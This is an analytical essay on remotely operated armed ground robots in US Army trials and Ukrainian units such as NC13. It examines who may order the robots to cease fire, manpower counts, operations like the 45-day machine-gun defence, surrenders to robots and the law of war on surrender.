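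If the infantry's cease-fire rule carried over, any soldier could stop a shared robot, but only one named leader at a time could order it to fire or resume. Before ordering it to resume, that leader would ask why someone had stopped it. If the robot passed to another squad, the leaders would have to hand over the authority to fire explicitly, but anyone could still stop it.

The objection is that a soldier who sees only part of the fight may stop a gun that is protecting someone else. Each extra stop button makes this more likely. If each person with a button has a 1 percent chance of pressing it wrongly during an attack, giving buttons to the squad leader and both fire team leaders would cause a false stop in about 3 percent of attacks, and giving them to all nine members of the squad would cause one in nearly 9 percent.

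Giving handsets to the three leaders seems a reasonable compromise, since a soldier beside the robot is normally close enough to shout to one of them. The handset should pause the gun without shutting down the robot, unlike the separate kill switch on SWORDS. A false stop would then interrupt fire for only a few seconds, because the leader could resume without waiting for the robot to restart. A button on the vehicle would be a poor substitute, because the soldier would have to run up to a firing gun to press it.

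The Army's control software could make this easier. Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who ran the office developing the new platoons, told Breaking Defense that "everything has its own controller" and that he wanted to combine the software, possibly into a single controller. Infantry on foot would use something like the phone-sized devices that some leaders already carry. If that works, a squad leader could in principle stop any nearby robot without carrying another handset. Rasch also worried about an enemy taking over a robot, so the system would still have to authenticate each order.

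### Counting the people

Supporters of ground robots often say that they save manpower. The trials give little support for this when the robots carry guns.

| Unit | People | Robots or guns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary machine gun team | 2 | 1 gun |
| ORIGIN operators and gunners | 6 | 3 armed robots |
| Wingman crew | 5, including the driver of the control vehicle | 1 armed robot |
| Rainey's proposed addition to a tank company | 10 | 4 robots |

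The ORIGINs needed two people per gun, the same as an ordinary machine gun team. The whole experimental platoon, with its drones and headquarters, had as many soldiers as two rifle squads. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that a cavalry unit began with two control vehicles for four robots and found that it needed a third. A colonel told Lacdan that in some cases the Army was using two soldiers per robot and wanted one soldier to control many.

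These figures leave out the people who support the robots, and none of the accounts gives their number. The experimental company trained with help from the manufacturers' representatives, and Rasch wanted equipment tough enough not to need "a whole bunch of contractors" to keep it running. Somebody also has to charge the batteries, load the ammunition and recover a robot that breaks down. A robot working close to a crowd or an enemy position may need guards too, as critics of SWORDS pointed out.

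The number of soldiers saved by using a robot squad in the cleared building depends heavily on the robots' autonomy. If one soldier can supervise all the robots, the platoon gets back eight of the squad's nine soldiers. If each robot needs two soldiers, three to five robots need six to ten people, which may be more than the squad they replace. These people could work from somewhere safer, which is a benefit even if it saves no manpower. Rainey said the point of the new units was "really about risk".

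Robots could more clearly reduce the number of soldiers needed for some unarmed jobs. Rainey pointed out that it can take four soldiers to carry one casualty on a stretcher. Moving four casualties at once would take 16 soldiers, whereas one robot could carry all four, accompanied by a medic. The medic could stop the robot by walking up to it.

An Army Reserve trial could provide better figures. *From manned breach to robotic maneuver* (Mashack, An and Walz, 2026) describes a comparison between a conventional engineer company and one with ground robots and drones, both clearing a path through obstacles. The measures were to include time, fuel, manpower and overall effectiveness. The article, published in February 2026, contains no results. It describes parts of the trial as finished, although its photo captions put the exercise in August. A fair manpower count would have to include the maintainers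 and the people who recover broken robots. Otherwise, a company could seem smaller just because some of its work had moved to another unit.

Having one soldier control many armed robots would require the fewest people, but that soldier would take longer to stop a robot from firing. Suppose an operator watches four gun cameras in turn, for five seconds each. If a civilian walks into one gun's line of fire at a random moment, the operator will take an average of 5.6 seconds to look at the right camera. A gun firing continuously at ten rounds a second would fire 56 rounds in that time. A second person watching the cameras would shorten the delay but would offset part of the reduction in staff.

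## Ukraine's strike robot units: assault and defence without infantry in front

In the US trials, soldiers on foot or in a control vehicle stayed close to the armed robots. Ukrainian units have sent robots to hold or attack positions with no soldiers in front of them. One of these units, NC13, has published a good deal about this. It is part of the 3rd Assault Brigade in Ukraine's Third Army Corps and carries out only strike missions, in which its robots shoot at the enemy or blow themselves up. Most of what outsiders know about NC13 comes from its commander, Mykola Zinkevych (call sign Makar), the corps, or the companies that make its robots, all of whom want it to look successful.

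### One machine gun for 45 days

NC13 claims that in 2025 a single robot stopped every Russian attempt to break through its part of the front for 45 days. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked buggy with a Browning M2 heavy machine gun on a remotely controlled turret. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) gives its price as $26,000 to $29,000 and its load as 300 rounds. The M2 fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so a full load lasts about 36 seconds in continuous fire.

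The robot depended on people and other machines to find its targets. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), corps officials describe aerial drones that watched the area continuously and reported movement in real time. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and opened fire. In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, Makar says that a command and observation post in the area requested the robot each time, and that its main job was to keep Russian troops from advancing. Makar describes it working from several positions, while the corps officials mention one key intersection.

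Every two days, the robot went back to a crew sheltering about 4 km behind the line, who serviced and reloaded the gun and recharged the battery. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries with its own money, so the robot was off duty for 4 to 8 percent of the time. Driving 4 km each way at its top speed of 7 km/h would add more than an hour per visit. It is unclear from the accounts who covered the ground while it was away.

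The accounts also disagree on the date. Business Insider puts the mission in December 2025, but Euromaidan Press had already reported it on 20 November, so it must have begun by 6 October. Ukrainian News' *AFU ground drone with machine gun holds position* reported that the corps announced the mission only on 22 December, which probably explains the mistake. Washington Technology places the mission in the summer. That fits Makar's statement in Tucha's *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (2026) that the mission was one of two that led the brigade to make NC13 a separate unit that September.

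The distance to the operator is just as uncertain. Washington Technology gives about 10 km. Washington Monthly (2026) puts the operators in a shelter two and a half miles (4 km) behind the line, but Business Insider puts the service crew at that distance, so one of the reports may have confused the two groups. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that a soldier can pilot the robot from up to 15 miles (24 km) away. This figure may instead be the distance the robot can travel, which is 25 km.

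LBC also reports Makar's claim that the Russians never realised they were facing a robot and never hit it. This would be remarkable, since Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that most of Ukraine's ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them. Bad weather may have helped hide the robot, but LBC also says the Russians advanced in conditions where ordinary drones could not see them, which is hard to reconcile with continuous surveillance from the air. The published video, described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground robot takes over trench duty*, shows the robot driving through a tree line and firing, which confirms that it fought but not that it held out for 45 days.

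### From a supply platoon to a strike unit

Makar began the war evacuating wounded soldiers and later led assault groups. Around May 2024, his battalion commander moved him to ground robots. For about a year, his platoon in the brigade's second assault battalion mostly used them to deliver supplies and bring back the wounded. LB.ua's *Вдалося імітувати атаку штурмової групи* (2026) dates the platoon's first strike operation to the spring of 2025. After the 45-day defence and a robot assault that ended with the capture of Russian soldiers, Brigadier General Andriy Biletsky, the corps commander, expanded the platoon into a separate strike unit on 2 September 2025.

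By December, each of the brigade's battalions had its own robot platoon, mostly for supply and evacuation, according to *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025). The brigade also had two robot companies, NC13 for strikes and Nova for supply and evacuation. NC13 ran a roughly six-week course for soldiers from other brigades, and some former NC13 members now command robot units elsewhere in the corps.

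In April 2026, a member of the unit told AFP that it had carried out more than 100 operations (*Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*, The Straits Times). In its anniversary statement that September, the unit claimed more than 160 successful operations and over 400 strikes on targets (*6,000 lives saved and over 400 strikes*, 2026). It also claimed more than 700 deployments of robots with guns or grenade launchers, totalling over 14,000 hours.

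The deployments lasted 20 hours each on average, close to the 24 hours that Deccan Herald gives as a typical robot's life. Spread over a year, 14,000 hours amounts to between one and two such robots on duty at any moment, on average. That is useful to a brigade short of soldiers, but it is a small part of what the brigade does.

The interviews also label the operations differently. Tucha reports more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines in nine months, which together roughly match the 160 operations. RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи не кровоточать* credits the unit with more than 419 successful missions behind Russian lines in nine months. It probably took the total number of strikes and called them all raids.

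Deccan Herald, citing the defence ministry, reports that armed or explosive ground robots carried out more than 9,000 missions nationwide in March 2026, up from 2,900 in November. NC13 had counted only about 100 operations in total by then, so the 9,000 may well include supply runs.

### How NC13 counts 6,000 lives

NC13 says its most important achievement is saving the lives of about 6,000 infantry. Makar told Tucha that this is the number of people whom robots replaced on strike missions. For example, destroying a dugout and the soldiers inside takes up to eight people, but NC13 sends two explosive robots instead.

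In dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*, he says an M2 machine gun has a crew of three or four. The unit has not published its calculation, but 400 strikes at eight people each and 700 deployments at four people each come to exactly 6,000. This may be a coincidence, but if the unit did calculate the total this way, it used the highest figure in both cases.

The 6,000 figure is a count of places on missions, so a soldier who stayed behind 20 times would be counted 20 times. Most soldiers also survive most missions. If 5 percent of those sent would have died, the robots saved 300 lives, and at 10 percent they saved 600. Either would be a great achievement for one unit, but nobody has published the casualty rate needed to choose between them.

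The commander of Nova, the supply company, counts in much the same way. In 24 Kanal's *Це був великий сюрприз для росіян*, he divides the 240 tonnes his robots moved during an offensive by the 20 kg one soldier can carry and gets 12,000 trips, or 12,000 soldiers. The number of trips is reasonable, but no army would use a different soldier for each trip, and without robots much of the cargo would presumably have gone by truck or not at all.

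### A crew at work

Tamar Jacoby, who wrote the Washington Monthly article, spent a night in NC13's operations room in the summer of 2026. The crew of a commander, three operators and a navigator had to drive three explosive robots to a Russian bunker about 50 km away. Each robot was three feet long and had a camera, satellite navigation and a Starlink terminal.

The operators first plotted the route on daytime satellite images. Until sunrise, they drove the robots using a grainy picture from each one alongside aerial footage that was a day or two old. After sunrise, a drone gave them a live view from above. The commander gave directions aloud. After about five hours, a few kilometres from the target, a single Russian drone blew up two of the robots, and the explosion destroyed the third.

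NC13 says that 75 percent of the robots it sends out reach their targets and complete their missions. At that rate, three robots would all fail only about once in 64 attempts if their failures were independent. The failures of these three were linked, because the robots had been travelling 30 to 40 yards apart and one had just backed up towards the others. The success rate for single robots is therefore a poor guide to how often a whole group gets through.

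The operation needed more than the five people in the room. Someone else flew the drone, and NC13's maintenance hub works with the manufacturer to improve each version of the robot. According to an interview with a robot school on vctr.media, every combat unit's workshop needs mechanics, welders and network engineers. Kyiv Post's *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots* describes the amount of staff and organisation needed to run dozens of robots in a battle as probably the biggest operational discovery.

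A robot with a gun also needs an operator who can shoot. Makar told Liuksikov that training a machine gunner is hard, and training one to use a remote turret and its software is harder. The interviews do not describe the shifts during the 45-day defence, but one person could not have stayed alert throughout. If three operators each worked eight hours a day and two mechanics serviced the robot, five people would have replaced a gun crew of three or four. This count leaves out drone pilots, whom an infantry position would also need.

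So a gun robot probably does not reduce the number of soldiers needed, and Makar says robots do not replace people because people have to run and maintain them. But robots do change where soldiers work and who can do the job. One of the three operators Jacoby watched was a double amputee, and the brigade encourages wounded veterans to return as drone operators. Makar told dev.ua that half his unit had previously gone absent without leave. Some of these people could not serve in a trench, and others might refuse to, so robots can give an army more usable soldiers even if each gun needs more of them.

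### What infantry still do

NC13's stated goal is to replace a third of the 3rd Assault Brigade's people on the battlefield with machines. NV's *Ukraine pushes robots into combat to cut losses on war's deadliest sectors* reports that Ukraine's forces as a whole plan to replace up to 30 percent of personnel on the hardest parts of the front with robots in 2026. Makar often says that robots could take over up to 80 percent of an infantry soldier's tasks. The share of tasks can be higher than the share of people replaced because a soldier who no longer carries supplies still has to be in the trench to do everything else.

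He does not expect the infantry to disappear. He told dev.ua that territory counts as Ukrainian where Ukrainian infantry are, and that every other part of the army should work for them. Nova's commander said that if the infantry left the forward positions, everything else, including the robots, would collapse. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, thought ground robots would struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry.

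The 45-day defence is some evidence against Tollast's view, but only for ground that Ukraine already held and that no Russian managed to enter. A machine gun on tracks cannot search a cellar, guard a prisoner or change its own battery. Deccan Herald reports that after robots clear a trench, soldiers must go forward to hold it or at least replace the batteries.

Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of the front in some sectors, or one for every 400 to 800 metres. The Droid's gun can hit targets up to 1 km away, so in open country one robot could cover the gap between two soldiers. Much of the time, the robot probably covers positions that would otherwise be empty rather than replacing a gun crew.

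Having fewer infantry may not make each soldier safer. Makar pointed out that if machines take over most tasks, the enemy will aim its own machines at the people who remain.

### Lyptsi: a position taken by machines

In December 2024, the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reported Ukraine's first ground attack using robots and small attack drones instead of infantry. The Khartia brigade of the National Guard carried it out near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* describes dozens of robotic systems, some with machine guns and others for laying or clearing mines, and reports that they destroyed the Russian positions. The brigade's spokesman did not give the date of the attack.

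Wall Street Journal reporters watched Ukrainian footage of the Lyptsi assault. According to their account, relayed in 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*, 50 aerial drones took part, Russian drones attacked the ground robots, and one robot fired back with its machine gun. Ukraine took the position. The reports do not say who occupied it afterwards or for how long, so the assault shows that machines can drive defenders out but does not show that they can hold the position.

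Soldiers of the 33rd Assault Regiment told reporters that they had combined the same elements in a smaller attack in July 2026, using robots with heavy machine guns alongside explosive drones and drones that directed the fire. According to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*, the Russians reported machine-gun fire over the radio without realising where it came from, and all the robots returned. The regiment was attacking a position and did not claim to have held it with robots.

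### Vivaldi: robots first, infantry after

Operation Vivaldi was a Ukrainian offensive around Lyman, in the north of the Donetsk region. Biletsky announced it on 15 September 2026, and the corps declared it over on 14 October, claiming to have retaken 277 square kilometres. According to *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*, Biletsky said drones and ground robots always went ahead of the infantry during assaults.

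NC13 fitted each explosive robot with two disposable rocket launchers. The robot fired both at a Russian position, then drove into it and exploded. LB.ua's *Третій армійський корпус показав нову тактику застосування ударних НРК по російських позиціях* (2026) reports that the operators sat tens of kilometres from the front. Makar said Russian soldiers repeatedly mistook these robots for the start of an infantry assault and left their positions. The unit also staged false attacks to make the Russians reveal their observation posts and guns, which let Ukrainian assault groups move up.

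Other robots scouted routes and cleared mines, while heavy aerial drones dropped small explosive robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines. Nova's robots then followed the infantry with ammunition and food. The bluff with the rocket launchers probably works because infantry often do follow the robots. If the Russians learned that no infantry would follow, they could stay in their dugouts and wait for the explosion, or shoot the robots before they arrived.

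It is hard to say how much of the success was due to robots. Ryan (2026), an analysis by Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, lists other factors: a reorganised command, strikes on Russian fuel and supply depots, and radio beacons that kept drones flying when the Russians jammed satellite navigation. TechRadar's *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (2026) relays a claim that electronic warfare units disrupted more than 20,000 Russian drone missions. In Ryan's view, the operation showed robots working as part of a force with infantry and other arms rather than replacing it. That seems right, and it matches Makar's advice to battalion commanders to plan what the robots will do before deciding how the infantry should proceed.

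### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

In early November 2026, Russian channels published footage of a much larger robot attack near Lyman. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), the channels counted 28 machines, of which 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives. The Russians say that their reconnaissance spotted the column and that drones stopped it. A Ukrainian website that cited Russian material dated the attack to 28 October, two weeks after the announced end of Vivaldi.

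The reported number of robots and the outcome come from Russian claims, and Ukraine's command had confirmed neither by 6 November. Still, the attack seems to have failed, and Axe (2026) concluded in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that "the Russian drones won this time". 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* states that no Ukrainian infantry took part, whereas Defence24 treats this as unknown.

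Russian sources cited in Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* blame a lack of air cover. If they are right, the 18 robots, which carried 36 rockets in total, had little of the drone support that found targets and struck defenders in the Lyptsi and July attacks. A column of slow vehicles is also easier to spot than two or three.

It is less clear that infantry would have helped. They would have faced the same drones, and some would have died. Washington Technology gives a range of $10,000 to $30,000 for a ground robot, so 28 of them cost between $280,000 and $840,000 without weapons. Losing that much is far better than losing a platoon. But infantry could have made use of a partial success. If two robots had reached and cleared a trench, somebody would still have had to get there before the Russians came back.

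### An order to fire and an order to stop

A fire order during the 45-day defence went roughly as follows. The observation post asked for the robot, and a drone pilot or someone watching the drone's video reported movement. Someone then confirmed that it was a threat, and the operator aimed through the turret's camera and fired. Makar says in Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* that the robot received multiple calls for fire and completed them all. None of the accounts identifies who confirmed targets or whether the operator could refuse.

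They contain almost nothing about stopping.

| Link in the order chain | Fire order | Cease-fire order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person decides | Observation post asks, drone crew reports, someone confirms, operator fires | No account names who may call it |
| Radio carries the order | From about 4 or 10 km away, depending on the account | Presumably the same link |
| Electronics act on it | The turret aims and fires on the operator's command | No account describes a stop switch or what the gun does if the link fails |
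| The gun responds | The M2 fires until the operator stops it or the belt runs out | No account mentions a way to stop a runaway gun |

The people who know what the robot does when it loses its link may be keeping quiet, because a published rule would tell the Russians what to expect when they jam it. NC13 must have some procedure for making the gun safe before anyone handles the ammunition belt, because the robot returned to its mechanics about 22 times with a heavy machine gun aboard. The gun, an M2, fires from a closed bolt, so a live cartridge normally sits in the chamber between bursts and can go off from the heat of the gun.

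The crew's layout suggests how long it might take to stop firing. If the drone pilot sees a civilian walking towards the target and has to tell the observation post, which then calls the operator, a second 1.5-second conversation increases the delay from the farmhouse example's 2.75 seconds to 4.25 seconds. The M2 would fire about 35 rounds in that time if the operator held the trigger down. An operator with the drone's video on a second screen can skip both conversations and stop after about ten rounds.

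In the room that Jacoby visited, everyone could hear the commander and see the drone's picture, so a spoken order to stop would reach all three operators at once. When the last robot was in danger, the whole team shouted at its operator to push on, and they could presumably have shouted "stop" just as quickly.

A commander has hours to cancel the order to an explosive robot, because it drives at a fast walking pace and does nothing irreversible until it detonates. A robot that also carries the rocket launchers takes three irreversible actions, the two shots and the explosion, and the commander can call off whatever remains after each shot. Cancelling depends on the link still working near the target, where the enemy has most reason to jam it.

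When no Ukrainian soldiers are near the robot, it is unlikely to shoot them by mistake. It can also stop firing whenever there is doubt, because no soldiers need its fire to protect them as they cross a field. But there is also no soldier on the spot who might notice a civilian or a raised hand, so the drone overhead is the only second observer. In Vivaldi, infantry followed the robots, and the order to cease fire became more important again because soldiers were moving towards the places the robots had just been shooting at.

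### Why a person pulls the trigger

The Ukrainians quoted here agree that a person should decide when to shoot, though for different reasons. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that civilians, including children and the elderly, still live where the army fights, and that letting robots decide to kill would be very dangerous. NC13's deputy commander told Jacoby that no machine can interpret the battlefield as a soldier does.

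Makar told dev.ua that the robot replaces the hands a soldier uses to hold a weapon. He described his unit as partly "autonomy haters". They accept software that helps with aiming or with watching a sector, but reject software that decides when to strike. They also don't want software to drive the robot from one place to another. This is stricter than most armies' policies and probably reflects how often vehicles get stuck.

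The Droid's software seems modest. Business Insider reports that the manufacturer claims the robot can plot its own course, but that outsiders don't know how far it can navigate or fight by itself. Makar said remote turrets are full of software with quirks that a gunner has to learn. Washington Technology mentions research at the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center on predicting how an enemy will attack. Such predictions could help put a robot in the right place early without giving it control of the gun.

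The unit and the corps consistently say that an operator fired the weapon during the 45-day defence, but reports often overstate the robot's autonomy. The OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry labelled as AI-generated, states that the AI system "directly engaged enemy forces".

The civilian argument is stronger than the one about hands, because it would still hold if the software were excellent at driving and aiming. It is weaker where civilians have left, as they often have in the most dangerous parts of the front. There, distrust of the software is the main reason a person is still involved in the decision, and 24 Kanal's report on the 28 robots already calls for elements of AI to cope with jamming.

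### Does distance make it easier to shoot?

A common objection to remote weapons is that they lower the threshold for using force. Commanders may order attacks they would not risk soldiers on, and operators may shoot more readily at people they see only on a screen. Lisa Shay had a similar worry about the soldiers operating SWORDS.

Robots clearly do make commanders willing to attack more often, and for NC13 that is a large part of their value. After losing three robots in one night, its officer in charge of explosive robots told Jacoby, "We can afford to lose them." Makar told Deccan Herald that it is better to throw in metal than people. Sending 28 soldiers to carry out the 28-robot attack would have been reckless.

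Ukrainians reply that their country did not choose this war and cannot fight it any other way. Livingstone reports that front-line units are at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some are as low as 30 percent. In NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives*, DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, says that Russia finds it cheaper to send people. Of Ukraine, he says, "We don't have people — so we build robots". The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* presents robots as the only way for Ukraine to fight on equal terms.

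For a country under invasion, this answers the charge that robots make it too easy to go to war. Attacking more often is also hard to criticise when the alternative is to lose ground or send infantry to die for it. The worry about the operator remains. A shortage of soldiers is a reason to put a robot in the trench, but the operator still has to identify a person before shooting at them.

Distance could make an operator either less or more likely to shoot the wrong person. A distant operator can wait for a better look, since waiting too long usually means losing, at most, a $29,000 machine. But the Droid's main task was suppression, which means shooting at places to keep people from moving, often without a clear view of anyone. Nobody has published how often robot operators and soldiers on the spot shoot the wrong person, so the effect of distance on the individual shot is unknown.

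The argument from necessity also answers the objection only for those who face the same necessity. According to Deccan Herald, President Zelensky hopes to sell Ukrainian unmanned systems abroad or trade them for weapons. A buyer that has plenty of soldiers and is not being invaded would get the same robots, and the objection would fully apply to that buyer.

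## Surrender to a robot: stopping in time to take prisoners

A remote operator has to identify people before shooting at them and notice when they surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian robots several times since 2025. In the best-documented case, the operators called off the detonation while the robot carrying the charge was on its way.

### The cardboard sign

In the summer of 2025, NC13, then still part of an assault battalion, attacked a Russian dugout in a treeline in the Kharkiv region. Infantry had already tried and failed to storm the area. The brigade announced the operation on 9 July but, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025), did not say when it had happened.

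Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* gives the fullest account, based on the brigade's statement, its video and an interview with the operators. An aerial drone hit the dugout, and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines with more than 20 kg of explosive in total blew up at the entrance. Part of the dugout was still standing, so the operators got an order to hit it again. A second robot was moving in when two surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender" in Russian.

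According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, the Ukrainians spotted the sign through a drone. The person who read it was therefore probably not the one driving the robot, and had to tell the robot's operator in time to stop the attack. The operators did not detonate the second charge. An officer flew a small Mavic drone down to the two men and beckoned them with its movements. They followed it and lay down, and Ukrainian soldiers took them prisoner. Infantry who had been waiting to clear the treeline took it in 15 minutes.

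The slow explosive robot gave everyone more time than a gun would have, and the operators could stop the attack by not sending the command to detonate. But if the link had failed, a robot set to finish its task could have killed two men who were holding up a sign. None of the accounts describes how NC13 had set this robot to respond to a lost link.

A month later, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the robot launched a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", and that 17 Russians came out. The other accounts agree on two prisoners, and the brigade had no reason to understate its success, so the columnist may have combined two operations.

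### Three men near Lyman

On 27 January 2026, the manufacturer DevDroid released footage of three Russian soldiers surrendering to a Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot with a machine gun. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers on the Front* places the incident near Lyman and attributes it to the same brigade. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) describes men in white winter camouflage leaving a badly damaged building and walking towards the robot one by one with their hands raised. They took off their gear and lay down beside the robot. Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean* reports that aerial drones had attacked the soldiers beforehand and that one of the men was wounded.

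The operator could have fired the machine gun at three enemy soldiers close by, but did not. It is unclear from the accounts whether the robot had been firing until then, or how the men knew what to do. They came out one at a time and removed their equipment, which suggests that somebody had instructed them, perhaps through a loudspeaker or a drone.

DevDroid advertised the capture as posing no risk to Ukrainian soldiers. But its research director, Oleg Fedorishin, later said he suspected that soldiers had been nearby and that drones had helped, according to Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”. Rușii se predau pe capete*. He was guessing, because units do not give the manufacturer full details. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* describes the usual practice, in which drone operators keep surrendering men in view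 and direct them towards Ukrainian lines until ground forces can take custody.

Some reports also exaggerated the machine's independence. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the robot autonomous, whereas Litnarovych describes it as remotely operated. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* lists software that detects and tracks targets, but a person could still decide when to shoot.

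### Competing firsts

The brigade called the Kharkiv operation the first in which unmanned systems alone had captured a position and taken prisoners. NC13's commander, Makar, repeated the claim in CNN's *'Robots don't bleed'*, but CNN found it hard to corroborate. President Zelensky announced a similar first in April 2026. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) took him to mean the Kharkiv operation, but 404 Media found it unclear which mission he meant.

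The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* calls the January surrender probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. In *The Advance of Robots on the Ukrainian Front*, Hambling (2026) more cautiously thought it was the first such incident on video, although the brigade had published footage of the cardboard sign six months earlier. Euromaidan Press has described both events as firsts.

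Soldiers surrendered to aerial drones much earlier. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes how Iraqi soldiers signalled their surrender to a US Pioneer drone in 1991 while it was checking the damage from a battleship's guns.

| Place and date | What the soldiers surrendered to | Who took them into custody |
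| --- | --- | --- |
| Faylaka Island, Kuwait, 1991 | An unarmed drone | Coalition troops who then landed on the island |
| Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | An approaching explosive robot, with drones overhead | Ukrainian soldiers, after the men had followed a drone |
| Near Lyman, January 2026 | A ground robot with a machine gun | Ukrainian soldiers, who may have been close by |

The January case may well be the first filmed surrender to a ground robot with a gun. The Kharkiv operation may be the first assault by ground robots and drones to end with prisoners. Both still needed infantry to collect the prisoners.

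### Two rules about stopping

The main treaty on these situations is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes people who clearly express an intention to surrender and those too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

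Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts Article 57 among the provisions most relevant to autonomous weapons. Article 41 mattered more at Kharkiv, because the dugout was a military target and the men in it were soldiers. Article 57 covers the civilian who walks across the line of fire in the farmhouse example.

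Russia and Ukraine have both joined the Protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind US forces, but they are still bound by the ban on attacking people who have surrendered. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already forbade killing or wounding an enemy who had surrendered, and lawyers widely regard the standard in Article 41 as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists it as Rule 47 in its study of customary law.

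The same study includes a duty to cancel or suspend attacks, but requires each side only to do "everything feasible" to comply. The US government has criticised the study's methods. A state outside the treaty therefore has more room to argue about the details of Article 57 than about whether it may shoot someone who is surrendering.

Neither article sets a maximum stop time, but both can apply to an attack that was lawful when it began. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands after the third round of a burst, the operator may not keep aiming at him after recognising that he is surrendering. The operator could not comply if the gun were unable to stop until its belt was empty.

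A mortar crew commits no crime if someone surrenders while the shell is in the air, because the law does not require the impossible. Jasutis and colleagues quote a US report on the 1991 Gulf War, according to which soldiers who surrender must communicate this at a time when the other side can receive and act on it. The same reasoning could excuse the last rounds of a burst, but it is a much weaker excuse for a commander who chose a robot that nobody could stop for several minutes when a controllable one was available.

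### Can a soldier surrender to a machine?

The US military's law of war manual requires that it be feasible for the other side to accept a surrender, a condition that Article 41 does not contain. This matters for robots because they cannot take anyone into custody. On a strict reading, the two men at Kharkiv would have remained lawful targets until they reached Ukrainian soldiers, even after holding up their sign.

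William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two officers who teach law at US military colleges, reject that reading in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). They accept that feasibility matters, but argue that a drone operator can meet the condition by seeing raised hands, acknowledging them and leading the person to a collection point, much as a lone infantry soldier would. They also argue that the drone does not need a weapon, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic.

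Jasutis and colleagues go further and reject the condition. They argue that protection begins when a soldier clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and that the word "offer" in the US manual wrongly suggests that the other side may decline. They accept that the battle can continue around someone who has surrendered, and that this person may be hit by accident.

Their reading fits the text of Article 41 better. It is also easier for a robot's operator to apply, because the operator can see a raised hand on a screen but may not know how far away the nearest friendly soldier is. The two readings differ less for ground robots than for aircraft, because a ground robot can stay beside a surrendered soldier for hours, whereas a small drone may have to leave within half an hour.

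Ukraine has tried to make surrender by drone easier to recognise with a programme called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier who has contacted its hotline goes to an agreed place, looks at the drone and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down in acknowledgement, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian soldiers while the Russian follows. Like the confirmation lights on the SWORDS console, the up-and-down movement shows the sender that the message has arrived. The men at Kharkiv had to improvise with cardboard because they had no such arrangement.

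### What the camera misses

An operator can rarely get a view that is both wide and detailed. Suppose a gun camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide is pointed at a building 100 metres away.

| Setting | Width of ground in view | Size of a raised hand on the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide, 60 degrees | 115 metres | About 1 pixel |
| Zoomed in, 6 degrees | 10 metres | About 12 pixels |

With the camera at its wide setting, the operator can see a figure leave the building but probably not whether its hands are empty. After zooming in, the operator can see the hands clearly but not a second man who comes out of a door 6 metres to the side. An aerial drone helps a lot by giving the other view, as long as its pilot can talk to the robot's operator. Defense One reports that the two have to stay in frequent contact anyway.

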